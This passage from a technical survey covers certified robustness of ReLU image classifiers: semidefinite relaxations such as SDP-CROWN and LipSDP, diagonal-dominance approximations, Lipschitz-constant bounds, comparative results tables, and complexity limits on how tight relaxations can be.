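To reduce geometric loss, the new version keeps the tilted set itself, as the affine image {Wx + b} of the previous layer's set. When the input set is an l2 ball, this describes the possible inputs to the first ReLU layer exactly. The approximation error from earlier layers still carries over to later ones.

The derivation is almost the same as before, but each neuron now gets its own multiplier λⱼ. Leaving out some further multipliers for the intervals and the untilted ellipsoid, the offset is

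h = −½[σ + (φ₁²/λ₁ − λ₁ẑ₁²) + … + (φₙ²/λₙ − λₙẑₙ²)].

The number σ must be at least λ₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + λₙ(zₙ − ẑₙ)² everywhere in the set. For a ball of radius R with all multipliers equal to λ, σ = λR² satisfies this and gives the old formula.

For the affine image of a ball of radius ε, that weighted sum of squares can be as large as the largest eigenvalue of

A = ε²Wᵀdiag(λ)W.

Requiring σ to be at least the largest eigenvalue of A is the same as requiring σI − A to be positive semidefinite. The matrix A has one row for each input to the layer, or 3,072 rows for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, and it changes whenever the multipliers change. Enforcing the constraint exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step.

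The 2025 version in effect used a crude substitute, setting σ to ε² times the largest λⱼ times the square of W's spectral norm. This is always large enough and works well when W has a small Lipschitz constant. A Lanczos estimate would be closer, but it errs low, which is unsafe.

### Scaled diagonal dominance

The new version bounds the eigenvalue from above using only sums of matrix entries. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. It is scaled diagonally dominant if multiplying its rows and columns by suitable positive numbers makes it diagonally dominant. A matrix that meets either condition is positive semidefinite.

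The proof uses Gershgorin's theorem. Let e be an eigenvalue of A with eigenvector v, and let vᵢ be the entry of v with the largest absolute value. Row i of Av = ev gives (e − Aᵢᵢ)vᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. Since |vⱼ| ≤ |vᵢ| for every j, e can exceed Aᵢᵢ by at most Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Aᵢⱼ|.

Replacing each entry Aᵢⱼ by Aᵢⱼlⱼ/lᵢ, for any positive numbers l₁, …, lₙ, leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Therefore

σ = the largest value, over all rows i, of Aᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Aᵢⱼ|, summed over j ≠ i,

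is always large enough, and σI − A is then scaled diagonally dominant. Gradient ascent optimises the scaling numbers together with the slopes and multipliers.

For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), equal scaling gives row sums of 3 and 2, so σ = 3. With l₂/l₁ = 0.618, both row sums equal the largest eigenvalue, 2.618.

Convolutional layers suit this method because the entry of A for two input values can be non-zero only if some position of the convolution window covers both. With a 4 × 4 window, each pixel shares a window only with pixels in the 7 × 7 square around it, so most entries of A are zero and the large ones lie near the diagonal. The program computes the non-zero entries in parallel on a graphics processor and never forms the full matrix.

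*DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) had already proposed this substitution as a general alternative to semidefinite programming. Replacing the semidefinite constraint with diagonal dominance gives a linear program, and replacing it with scaled diagonal dominance gives a second-order cone program. Both are much faster to solve than the original semidefinite program.

Robustness researchers had also used the idea. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses it to prove that certain layers never increase the distance between two inputs. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) use it to find, without running a solver, feasible points of LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant. They suggest setting the scaling numbers by a fixed rule instead of optimising them. According to *Scalable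 Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the resulting bounds are often tighter than those of the earlier solver-free method.

### What the substitution loses

Replacing a semidefinite constraint in the dual with a stricter, simpler one cannot create a false certificate, because every point that satisfies the simpler constraint is still dual feasible. However, the stricter constraint may exclude the best dual points and so loosen the bound. Any such loosening is part of the solver gap, but more iterations do not remove it.

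The row sums use absolute values, so they ignore cancellation between positive and negative entries. Consider the matrix

(1, ½, ½), (½, 1, −½), (½, −½, 1).

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1.5. Making every entry positive would raise this to 2, and no choice of scaling numbers brings σ below 2. A two-row matrix never has this problem, because flipping the sign of one variable makes a negative off-diagonal entry positive.

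Zheng, Sootla and Papachristodoulou (2019), in *Block Factor-width-two Matrices and Their Applications*, describe the restriction differently, defining a scaled diagonally dominant matrix as a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each involve only two rows and columns. In the primal, the matching relaxation requires only the 2 × 2 principal submatrices of X to be positive semidefinite. It therefore enforces cᵀXc ≥ 0 only for vectors c with at most two non-zero entries.

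Zheng, Sootla and Papachristodoulou warn that the restricted problem may have an optimum far from the original one, or no feasible point. In SDP-CROWN, the restricted problem is always feasible because the verifier can always make σ larger. How far the optimum moves depends on the problem. Majumdar and colleagues cite an application in statistics where scaled diagonal dominance was over 1,000 times faster than the standard approach on 100 × 100 matrices and lost only 2 to 3 per cent of the optimum.

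*A predictor-corrector algorithm for semidefinite programming that uses the factor width cone* (2023) quotes a worst-case bound on how far a matrix that passes the 2 × 2 test can be from the positive semidefinite matrices. For n × n matrices of trace one, the distance is at most (n − 2)/n. This bound is weak for large n because it is almost 1, while a positive semidefinite matrix of trace one has a norm of at most 1.

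Two known methods give up some speed to recover tightness. Majumdar and colleagues describe a method that solves the restricted problem, uses the solution to choose a new basis, and solves again in that basis. The second solve never makes the result worse. Zheng, Sootla and Papachristodoulou apply the pairwise condition to blocks of rows instead of single rows. Larger blocks give a better approximation but require larger semidefinite constraints. Affine-image SDP-CROWN uses neither method and relies only on the scaling numbers.

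The paper does not measure how much the substitution loosens the bound on real networks. For the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, A is small enough for a full eigenvalue decomposition. A verifier could use one to compute a tighter σ for the final multipliers, with an allowance for rounding, and might certify a few more images.

### Results for the affine-image version

On the retrained networks, the affine-image version verified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more than the original SDP-CROWN. The gain must come mainly from the free slopes, because both versions used the same balls. The largest improvement was on the MNIST MLP, from 32.5 to 44 per cent, and branch and bound raised this to 49.5 per cent.

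The attack bound for the MNIST MLP was 50.5 per cent in these tests, down from 54 per cent in 2025 and below BM-Full's reported 53 per cent. Several other verifiers had identical results in both papers, which suggests that the network and images were the same. If so, either BM-Full certified at least five images that the newer attack broke, or one of the figures is wrong. Neither paper discusses the discrepancy.

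The next table covers the networks without Lipschitz regularisation. For these networks, the verifier applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer, and the original SDP-CROWN used the extension that includes the chords. The last five columns are percentages of images.

| Network | l2 radius | Product of spectral norms | BICCOS | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound | Attack bound |
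|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary training | 0.15 | 1,132 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST CNN-small, trained against attacks | 0.25 | 514 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, ordinary training | 8/255 | 325 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 632 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 446 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

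The Lipschitz product verified no images on any of these networks. On CNN-A-Adv, the original SDP-CROWN verified fewer images than BICCOS. The affine-image version verified about three times as many as BICCOS and took 25 seconds per image, compared with 123 for BICCOS. Adding branch and bound raised the affine-image version's share of images verified to 49 per cent and its time to 49 seconds per image. To keep each case fast, the search fixes the affine-image multipliers at their initial optimum, so it computes the most computationally intensive term only once.

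Chiu and colleagues also compared average bounds over 20 images with parts of the method switched off. On the networks without regularisation, freeing the slopes tightened the bound, adding the affine image tightened it further, and optimising the scaling numbers gave the tightest bound. The advantage over the older methods grew with the perturbation radius.

On CNN-A-Adv, the verified accuracy is still 14.5 points below the attack bound. Nobody has published the exact semidefinite optimum for this network at this radius, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the relaxation, diagonal dominance, the 150-second limit, or attacks that missed a vulnerable image. The approximations in later layers probably account for part of it, since only the first layer keeps its exact shape.

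The method currently supports only ReLU networks. Its formula also covers other norms, including l-infinity, but all the published tests use l2 perturbations.

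## Semidefinite bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant

Most of the verifiers described so far start over for every image. The Lipschitz product, the simple baseline in the l2 tests, is computed once from the weights, and each new image then takes only a forward pass and a division. But the product is often far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, which is NP-hard to compute. A semidefinite program can give a tighter bound, and it still has to be solved only once per network.

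### From a constant to a certified radius

Suppose L is an upper bound on the l2 Lipschitz constant of the function from images to logit vectors. An attacker who moves the image a distance d then moves the logit vector by at most Ld. The most efficient way to close the margin between the right logit and the highest wrong one is to lower the first and raise the second by the same amount s. This closes 2s of margin and moves the logit vector by √2·s. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·d, and the prediction cannot change within the radius

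R = margin / (√2·L).

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves this rule and introduces LipSDP, the semidefinite program that most later work on Lipschitz bounds builds on. For an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, Syed and Hu report a bound of 17.32. An image with a correct-class logit of 9.1 and a highest wrong logit of 6.3 has a margin of 2.8, which gives a certified radius of 0.114 with this bound and 0.105 with an older method's bound of 18.79. A lower Lipschitz bound raises every image's radius by the same proportion.

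The rule is much weaker against l-infinity attacks. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the l-infinity radius is 28 times smaller than the l2 radius, or 0.004, which is about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Certifying the perturbation size of 0.1 used in earlier MNIST tests would require a margin of about 69.

A verifier can also bound the Lipschitz constant of each logit difference separately, which never gives a smaller radius and often gives a larger one. With ten classes, this takes 45 solves, one per pair, but the resulting bounds still apply to every image.

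### The LipSDP matrix inequality

LipSDP compares two arbitrary inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, let d be the difference between the inputs, p = W₀d the difference between the ReLU inputs, and q the difference between the ReLU outputs. The slope of a ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1, so each qᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ, and

qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each neuron a non-negative multiplier tᵢ and puts these on the diagonal of a matrix T. It then minimises ρ subject to the condition that the block matrix

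(−ρI, W₀ᵀT), (TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T)

has no positive eigenvalue. Here W₁ is the output weight matrix. Multiplying out the condition for a vector (d, q) gives

‖W₁q‖² − ρ‖d‖² + 2Σ tᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0.

The sum is never negative for differences that the network can produce, so ‖W₁q‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The multiplier tᵢ is the weight on neuron i's slope constraint in this proof. Each additional layer adds one row of blocks.

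The same argument works for other activation functions with known slope limits. Fazlyab and colleagues use a slope range of 0 to 1 for the sigmoid too, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that its slope never exceeds ¼. The narrower range would tighten the bound.

### Why a suboptimal multiplier is still valid

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both of its weight matrices have spectral norm √2, which makes the Lipschitz product 2. If both multipliers equal t and we set ρ = t, the left side of the inequality above becomes

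(1 − t)(q₁ + q₂)² − t(q₁ − q₂ − d)².

This expression is never positive when t is at least 1, so every such t proves the bound √t. The optimum, t = 1, gives the exact constant. A solver that stopped at t = 1.5 would return 1.22, and one that stopped at t = 4 would return 2, which is no better than the product. At t = 0.9 the expression is positive for q₁ = q₂ = 1 and d = 0, and no value of ρ changes this because ρ multiplies d².

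LipSDP also has a relaxation gap. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so its Lipschitz constant is again 1, but LipSDP's optimum is 2. The slope constraints allow both ReLUs to be fully on at once, although no input turns both on.

This example also weakens one piece of evidence for LipSDP's accuracy. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP's bounds tighter than those of two earlier methods and very close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. They treat that norm as a lower bound on the true constant and conclude that LipSDP is nearly exact. But the norm can exceed the true constant, as it does for the network that computes x, where the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1.

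The original paper also proposed multipliers for pairs of neurons, as the most accurate version of the method. These are invalid because they rely on the false assumption that the gap between two neurons' outputs changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in the gap between their inputs. If one ReLU's input rises from 1 to 2 and another's from −2 to −1, the gap between the inputs stays the same, but the gap between the outputs grows by 1. Sulehman and Mu (2024), in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, credit a 2021 paper by Pauli and others with disproving this version. Using one multiplier per neuron remains valid, as does using one per layer, which needs less computation.

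### Splitting the network

The table lists the main ways to compute a bound from LipSDP, with the largest tests reported for each.

| Method | LipSDP's optimum | Largest reported network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the whole program | Kept | One hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 12 minutes |
| Split the network into subnetworks | Loosened | 500 layers of 100 neurons | 12 minutes |
| Split the matrix into blocks | Kept | 50 layers of 50 neurons | Faster than the whole program beyond about 20 layers |
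| Minimise an eigenvalue function | Kept if the solver converges | ImageNet classifiers | – |
| Solve one small program per layer | Loosened | 100 layers of 50 neurons | Over an hour at 5,000 layers |
| Use a closed formula per layer | Loosened | 5,000 layers of 50 neurons | Under an hour |

Fazlyab and colleagues scaled to 50,000 neurons by splitting the network into five-layer pieces, bounding each piece in parallel and multiplying the bounds. The product is a valid bound but a loose one, because the change that one piece amplifies most may not produce the change that the next piece amplifies most. Splitting the |x| network between its two weight matrices gives the Lipschitz product of 2 again.

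Cutting by depth does not help with wide layers. Sulehman and Mu therefore also cut convolutional networks by width, which is possible because each patch of the output depends on only a patch of the input. They combine the patches' constants by taking the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. This rule can give too low a bound for the original network when the input patches overlap. For example, a 2 × 2 filter of ones on a 3 × 3 image has four outputs, each with constant 2, so the rule gives 2.83. But the image with rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1) has length 6 and makes every output 9. The output vector then has length 18, so the true constant is at least 18/6 = 3. The square root of the sum of squares gives 4 here and is always a valid upper bound.

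### Two reformulations with the same optimum

LipSDP's matrix links only neighbouring layers, so chordal decomposition can split it into smaller blocks. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) prove that this gives exactly the same bound. Their test networks had random weights and only two inputs, and the decomposition was not necessarily faster for networks of up to about ten layers. They also report bounds that fall at least tenfold as they couple more neurons. These smaller bounds rely on the invalid pair multipliers, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that only the uncoupled version certifies the constant in general.

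Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, adapted SDP-FO's approach. They first bound how much each neuron's output can change when the input moves by at most 1. These bounds follow from the weights, so they rule out no change the network can produce, and they also bound the trace of the primal matrix. The solver can then replace the semidefinite constraint with an eigenvalue penalty, as the spectral bundle method does, and use the trace bound as the penalty's weight.

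Wang and colleagues prove that the new problem gives the same Lipschitz bound as LipSDP. Their solver, LipDiff, starts from multipliers that reproduce the Lipschitz product, so a user can stop it at any time and have a bound no worse than that product. It uses automatic differentiation and the Lanczos method, which let it handle ImageNet classifiers.

As with SDP-FO, a proof needs a guaranteed bound on the final eigenvalue instead of a Lanczos estimate. The trace limit multiplies any error in the eigenvalue, and it can be large in deep networks because it contains products of squared spectral norms. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the limit for a single neuron in the tenth layer can be about a million.

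### A bound from one layer at a time

ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, developed, works through the layers in order. At each layer it bounds how far the input must have moved to produce a given change q in that layer's outputs. For the first layer, with weights W and a diagonal matrix Λ of multipliers,

‖d‖² ≥ ‖d‖² − 2qᵀΛ(Wd − q) ≥ qᵀMq, where M = 2Λ − ΛWWᵀΛ.

The first inequality uses the slope constraints, and the second takes the smallest value over all d. The calculation is repeated at the next layer with M in place of the identity matrix, which gives a new M equal to 2Λ − ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ, where the M inside the formula is the previous layer's. After the last hidden layer, the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is now the output weight matrix, is an upper bound on the squared Lipschitz constant, and no matrix in the calculation has a dimension larger than the widest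 layer.

Syed and Hu prove that any positive multipliers that keep every M positive definite give a valid constant, so the argument does not require the best Λ.

ECLipsE chooses each Λ by solving a small semidefinite program that accounts for the next layer but not later ones, so the choice may not be the best for the whole network. ECLipsE-Fast needs no solver, because it sets every multiplier in a layer to 1/s, where s is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ for that layer. Its bound never exceeds the Lipschitz product. For the |x| network, s is 2 and the bound is √2, between the product of 2 and the optimum of 1. Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times on deeper networks, with bounds very close to those of existing methods and sometimes better.

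Syed and Hu noticed that c/s also works for any c between 0 and 2. For the |x| network this gives √(2/c), which is 1.24 at c = 1.3 and approaches the exact answer as c approaches 2. They also used diagonal dominance to derive a version that replaces s with row sums, and derived another that treats the diagonal of the matrix separately. On four MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, this last version lowered ECLipsE-Fast's bounds by 3 to 8 per cent. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the row-sum version did best, lowering the bound from 74.57 to 67.64. Setting c = 1.3 lowered the bounds on the MNIST networks but raised them on the deep random ones. Since every version gives a valid bound, Syed and Hu suggest computing them all and keeping the smallest.

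Power iteration underestimates s, which amounts to using a c slightly above 1. The freedom in choosing c makes this error harmless in the hidden layers, so only the final eigenvalue needs a guaranteed upper bound.

*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) extends the layer-by-layer approach to other architectures. It treats the layers as time steps of a dynamical system, so the method can include nonlinear pooling layers.

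### Neural networks in feedback systems

Lipschitz bounds are also useful when a neural network controls a machine. The network's output changes the machine's state, which becomes the network's next input, so a guarantee has to cover every state the system might reach. In September 2026, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* used LipSDP and its faster variants to bound a system's incremental gain, the largest ratio of the change in its behaviour over a run to the change in the disturbance that caused it.

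The traditional small-gain method represents the network only by its Lipschitz constant. The new method keeps the multipliers that a Lipschitz method finds for all layers but the last. It then solves a small semidefinite program that covers the last layer and the controlled system. The method alternates between these two steps. This program's size depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the network's depth.

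The paper's experiments used random networks with 50 neurons per layer on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. They also included a simulated spacecraft docking, in which a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a conventional controller and each thruster's force may be off by 5 per cent. Each cell gives the small-gain bound followed by the new method's bound, and lower is better.

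| Source of the multipliers | 20 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers | Docking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue form (LipDiff) | 7.40, 6.51 | 7.35, 6.49 | Out of memory | 1.79, 1.23 |
| ECLipsE | 7.86, 6.88 | 7.67, 6.74 | Over an hour | 1.96, 1.38 |
| Closed form with row sums | 9.28, 7.75 | 9.47, 7.88 | 7.61, 6.92 | 2.08, 1.46 |
| Closed form with c/s | 10.75, 8.60 | 14.74, 10.32 | 10.61, 8.52 | 2.10, 1.48 |

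A single semidefinite program for the whole system gave bounds of 6.48 at 20 layers and 1.15 for the docking problem, but ran out of memory at 80 layers. The eigenvalue form came closest to these bounds, and only the closed forms finished at 5,000 layers. For the docking problem, how much of the network's structure the analysis kept mattered more than the choice of Lipschitz method, since even the new method's worst bound, 1.48, was lower than the best small-gain bound.

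### One constant for every input

For image classifiers, the main advantage of a global constant is that it takes little computing time per image. A 12-minute solve spread over 10,000 test images averages 0.07 seconds each, while SDP-FO takes up to 15 minutes per problem on small networks. The same constant can also be used to certify images that arrive after deployment.

The drawback is that the constant has to hold at the steepest point of the network, however far that is from the image. Suppose the margin at input x is

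3 − ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 10).

At x = 0 the margin is 3, and it stays positive until x reaches 3. But beyond x = 10 the margin falls with slope 6, so the global constant is 6 and the certified radius is only 0.5. LipSDP computes this constant exactly, so a better solver would not increase the radius. LipSDP's matrix does not include the biases, which determine where each ReLU switches on, so two networks with the same weights and different biases always get the same bound.

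A local constant only has to hold near one input. In the example, the second ReLU is off throughout the range from −3 to 3. Deleting it lowers the constant to 1 and raises the certified radius to the true value of 3. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) gives a sequence of semidefinite programs for both global and local constants. But a local constant requires a new computation for each image, so it lacks the global constant's main advantage.

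Global Lipschitz constants are most useful for networks whose training keeps the constant small. Fazlyab and colleagues found much lower Lipschitz bounds on MNIST networks trained for robustness than on ordinary ones. The larger CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv was also trained against attacks, but its Lipschitz product is 632. Certifying an image with a margin of 2 at the l2 radius of 32/255 would require a constant of at most about 11, so a semidefinite bound would have to be 56 times lower than the product.

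## What a faster solver cannot fix

Even a solver that instantly returned the exact optimum of the semidefinite relaxation would not reduce the relaxation gap. This gap is provably modest on some networks but, unless P = NP, must be large on others.

### A square-root advantage on random networks

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the semidefinite relaxation can beat the triangle relaxation by a factor that grows with the size of the network. Their theorem covers a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLUs. Each weight into the hidden layer is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. There are no biases, each input ranges from −1 to 1, and the objective is the sum of all the ReLU outputs. Then

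triangle optimum ≥ md/2,  semidefinite optimum ≤ γ(m√d + d√m),

where γ is a fixed constant. The bound on the triangle optimum always holds, and the semidefinite one fails with probability at most e^−(m+d). When m = d, the ratio between the two optima grows at least as fast as √d.

The triangle half of the proof uses the centre of the box, where every ReLU outputs 0. Over the whole box, each ReLU's input ranges from −d to d, so the chord allows an output of d/2 at the centre. All m ReLUs can take this value at once.

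The semidefinite half is easiest to follow with real neuron values. Let x be the input vector, z the vector of ReLU outputs and W the weight matrix. Each output equals either 0 or its input, so

‖z‖² = zᵀWx ≤ ‖z‖ · ‖W‖ · ‖x‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The length of x is at most √d, so the length of z is at most √d·‖W‖, and the sum of m outputs is at most √m times that. The same steps work in the relaxation, with matrix entries in place of the products. A random matrix of this kind has a spectral norm of about √m + √d, which gives the bound.

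With 784 inputs, as in MNIST, and 784 hidden neurons, the triangle optimum is at least 307,000 and the semidefinite optimum is at most about 44,000. The true maximum is at least about 8,800, the average value at a random corner of the box. The semidefinite bound is therefore at most about five times the true maximum. This factor does not grow with the network as long as the numbers of hidden neurons and inputs stay equal (m = d), whereas the triangle relaxation's error factor does.

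The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and random weights, and trained networks do not have random weights. It helps explain why semidefinite bounds are so much better on verification-agnostic networks, but it cannot be used to predict how much better they will be.

### Exact for one layer, loose for two

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the semidefinite relaxation has no gap. Zhang looks for the smallest l2 change to the input that brings the hidden layer's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. An ordinary attack, which only has to raise a wrong logit above the correct one, is the limiting case in which ρ goes to infinity.

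In an example with a single ReLU, the input starts at −1 and the output must come within ρ of 1. For ρ below 1, the input has to rise to 1 − ρ, so the true distance is 2 − ρ. Zhang proved that the relaxation is exact when ρ is below ½ or at least 1, and loose in between. At ρ = 0.8, the true distance is 1.2, but the relaxation gives 1.04.

The relaxation assigns one vector to the constant 1 and one to each neuron, and it is exact only if all these vectors lie on one line. At ρ = 0.8, the best input vector does not lie on the line along the constant's vector. Its component along that line, which represents the input neuron's value, is −0.28. A real ReLU would output 0 for this value, but the relaxation gives 0.24.

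Zhang explains geometrically when this happens. The input vectors that cannot reach the target ball fill the inside of one branch of a hyperbola, whose tip is on the line. The starting point is inside this branch, and solving the relaxation means finding the shortest way out. When ρ is small, the branch is wide and the shortest way out is through the tip, which is the real solution. When ρ is larger, the branch is narrow and it is shorter to leave through the side.

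A second layer makes this worse. The network ReLU(ReLU(x)) computes the same function as ReLU(x), but its relaxation is different. The first ReLU's output now only has to lie outside another hyperbola instead of inside a ball, so it can leave the line too. At ρ = 0.4, the one-layer relaxation gives the true distance, 1.6, while the two-layer relaxation gives 1.43. From this starting point, the two-layer relaxation is loose for every ρ between 0 and 1. A practical verifier would delete the second ReLU because its input is never negative, but most layers in a real network can't be removed this way.

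For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proved exactness under two conditions. Let ẑ be the target, ẑ_min its smallest entry, and κ = ‖W‖² · ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, a number that is large when W is badly conditioned. The relaxation is exact if

ρ < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx − ẑ‖∞ < ẑ_min² / (2ρκ),

where x is the original input. It is also exact in the trivial case where the original output is already in the ball.

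These conditions are narrower than "exact for one layer" suggests. They make every output in the ball positive, so every ReLU is on and the original problem is already convex. The exactness result does not contradict the earlier two-ReLU example, in which a network with one hidden layer had a true maximum of 2 and a semidefinite optimum of 2.41.

Zhang also tested a convolutional MNIST classifier on 1,000 problems for each setting. With only the first layer, the relaxation was exact in up to 100 per cent of cases. With two or more layers, it was never exact. The test is harsh because it counts an error of 1 per cent as a failure, whereas a certificate only needs a bound with the correct sign. On a small network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, the relaxation of the ordinary attack problem was often nearly exact.

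### What complexity theory rules out

Computing the true maximum is NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that closely approximating the robust radius is also hard for l1 perturbations, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. Suppose a network's true robust radius is r₀ and a certifier returns a smaller radius r. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time certifier can keep r₀/r below about ln n on every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, so we should expect an efficient certifier to return only about a ninth of the true radius on some networks of roughly that size.

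Weng and colleagues' proof encodes Set Cover as a robustness problem. Set Cover is the problem of finding the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every element, and approximating the answer well is known to be NP-hard. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also ruled out algorithms that take somewhat longer than polynomial time.

The limits on approximating the network's output are stricter. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. If a network's maximum is either zero or positive, an estimate within any factor of it is zero in the first case and positive in the second. Such an estimate would therefore decide whether the maximum is positive,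 which is itself an NP-hard problem.

The main construction turns a graph whose nodes have k colours into a network with k inputs. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains k nodes of different colours that are all linked to each other, and at least 1 lower otherwise. Finding such a group of nodes is a classic hard problem.

An exact verifier can list a network's linear pieces and solve a linear program on each. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has up to about n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. The same work shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm is fundamentally faster in the worst case.

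Allowing a fixed additive error instead of a multiplicative one does not help when a network runs repeatedly on its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that finding the worst output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard for networks only four neurons wide. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can do it.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that finding an l-infinity attack is also NP-hard, so some of the gap between verified accuracy and the attack bound may come from weak attacks.

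A solver can be provably within 1 per cent of the relaxation's optimum without contradicting the hardness theorems. The multiplicative-weights theorem bounds the solver gap, while the hardness theorems concern the distance to the true maximum, which includes the relaxation gap. An interior-point method can solve the semidefinite relaxation to any reasonable accuracy in polynomial time, so if the relaxation's optimum were always close to the true maximum, we would have an efficient approximation of the kind the hardness theorems rule out. Unless P = NP, the relaxation gap must therefore be large on some networks, and the same is true of any tighter relaxation that can be solved in polynomial time. The π/2 guarantee for matrix norms is consistent with the hardness theorems because it covers a more specialized problem.

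The networks in these hardness proofs are constructed to encode combinatorial problems, and nobody has shown that trained networks resemble them. On the trained MNIST network MLP-SDP, for instance, the bound certified by the layered semidefinite program reached the bound found by attack.

### What convex relaxations can express

Researchers have also studied which functions a relaxation can bound exactly when we can choose the network that computes them. The triangle relaxation can bound almost none exactly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof by Baader and others that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds on the unit square for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

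One such network is

x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

For inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1], the function x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a true maximum of 1. The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by a chord, which gives x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ½ and reaches 1.5. The semidefinite relaxation gives (1 + √2)/2, about 1.21, and adding the chord constraint does not lower this bound.

A multi-neuron relaxation, which describes several neurons jointly with linear constraints, can give a tighter bound. The inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ holds on the whole square and gives the exact bound of 1. Mao and colleagues nested such networks to obtain exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs.

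But multi-neuron relaxations have a barrier too. If a layer can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1), any convex set that contains all its possible outputs also contains (1, 1). Mao and colleagues built a network with such a layer, in which the next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from its outputs u₁ and u₂. The true minimum is 1, but a relaxation that treats each layer separately allows the point (1, 1), so its lower bound is 0 or less. Scaling up the last layer's weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

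Relaxing several layers together fixes this example, but not the general problem. For any fixed share of the layers below 100 per cent, Mao and colleagues found networks on which even the best joint relaxation of that share has an arbitrarily large error. Their proof inserts layers that copy their input, which pushes the two halves of the bad example too far apart for the relaxation to cover both at once. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks.

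This result has been called a universal convex barrier, but that name is broader than the theorem. A convex formulation that covers the whole network at once can be exact, as Brown and colleagues' completely positive program shows, but that program is as hard to solve as the original problem. The theorem also does not directly cover the semidefinite relaxation, which passes products of neuron values between layers as well as the values themselves.

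Mao and colleagues also proved that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by a ReLU network that a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its exact range, so using it for verification would require knowing that range in advance. The theorem is more relevant to training, because it shows that a network can compute a complex function and still be easy to verify, provided that the verifier uses a relaxation stronger than the triangle.

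### Tighter bounds or more branches

No efficient relaxation is always tight, so a verifier that must decide every case eventually has to split the problem. The practical choice is how much time to spend computing each bound before splitting again.

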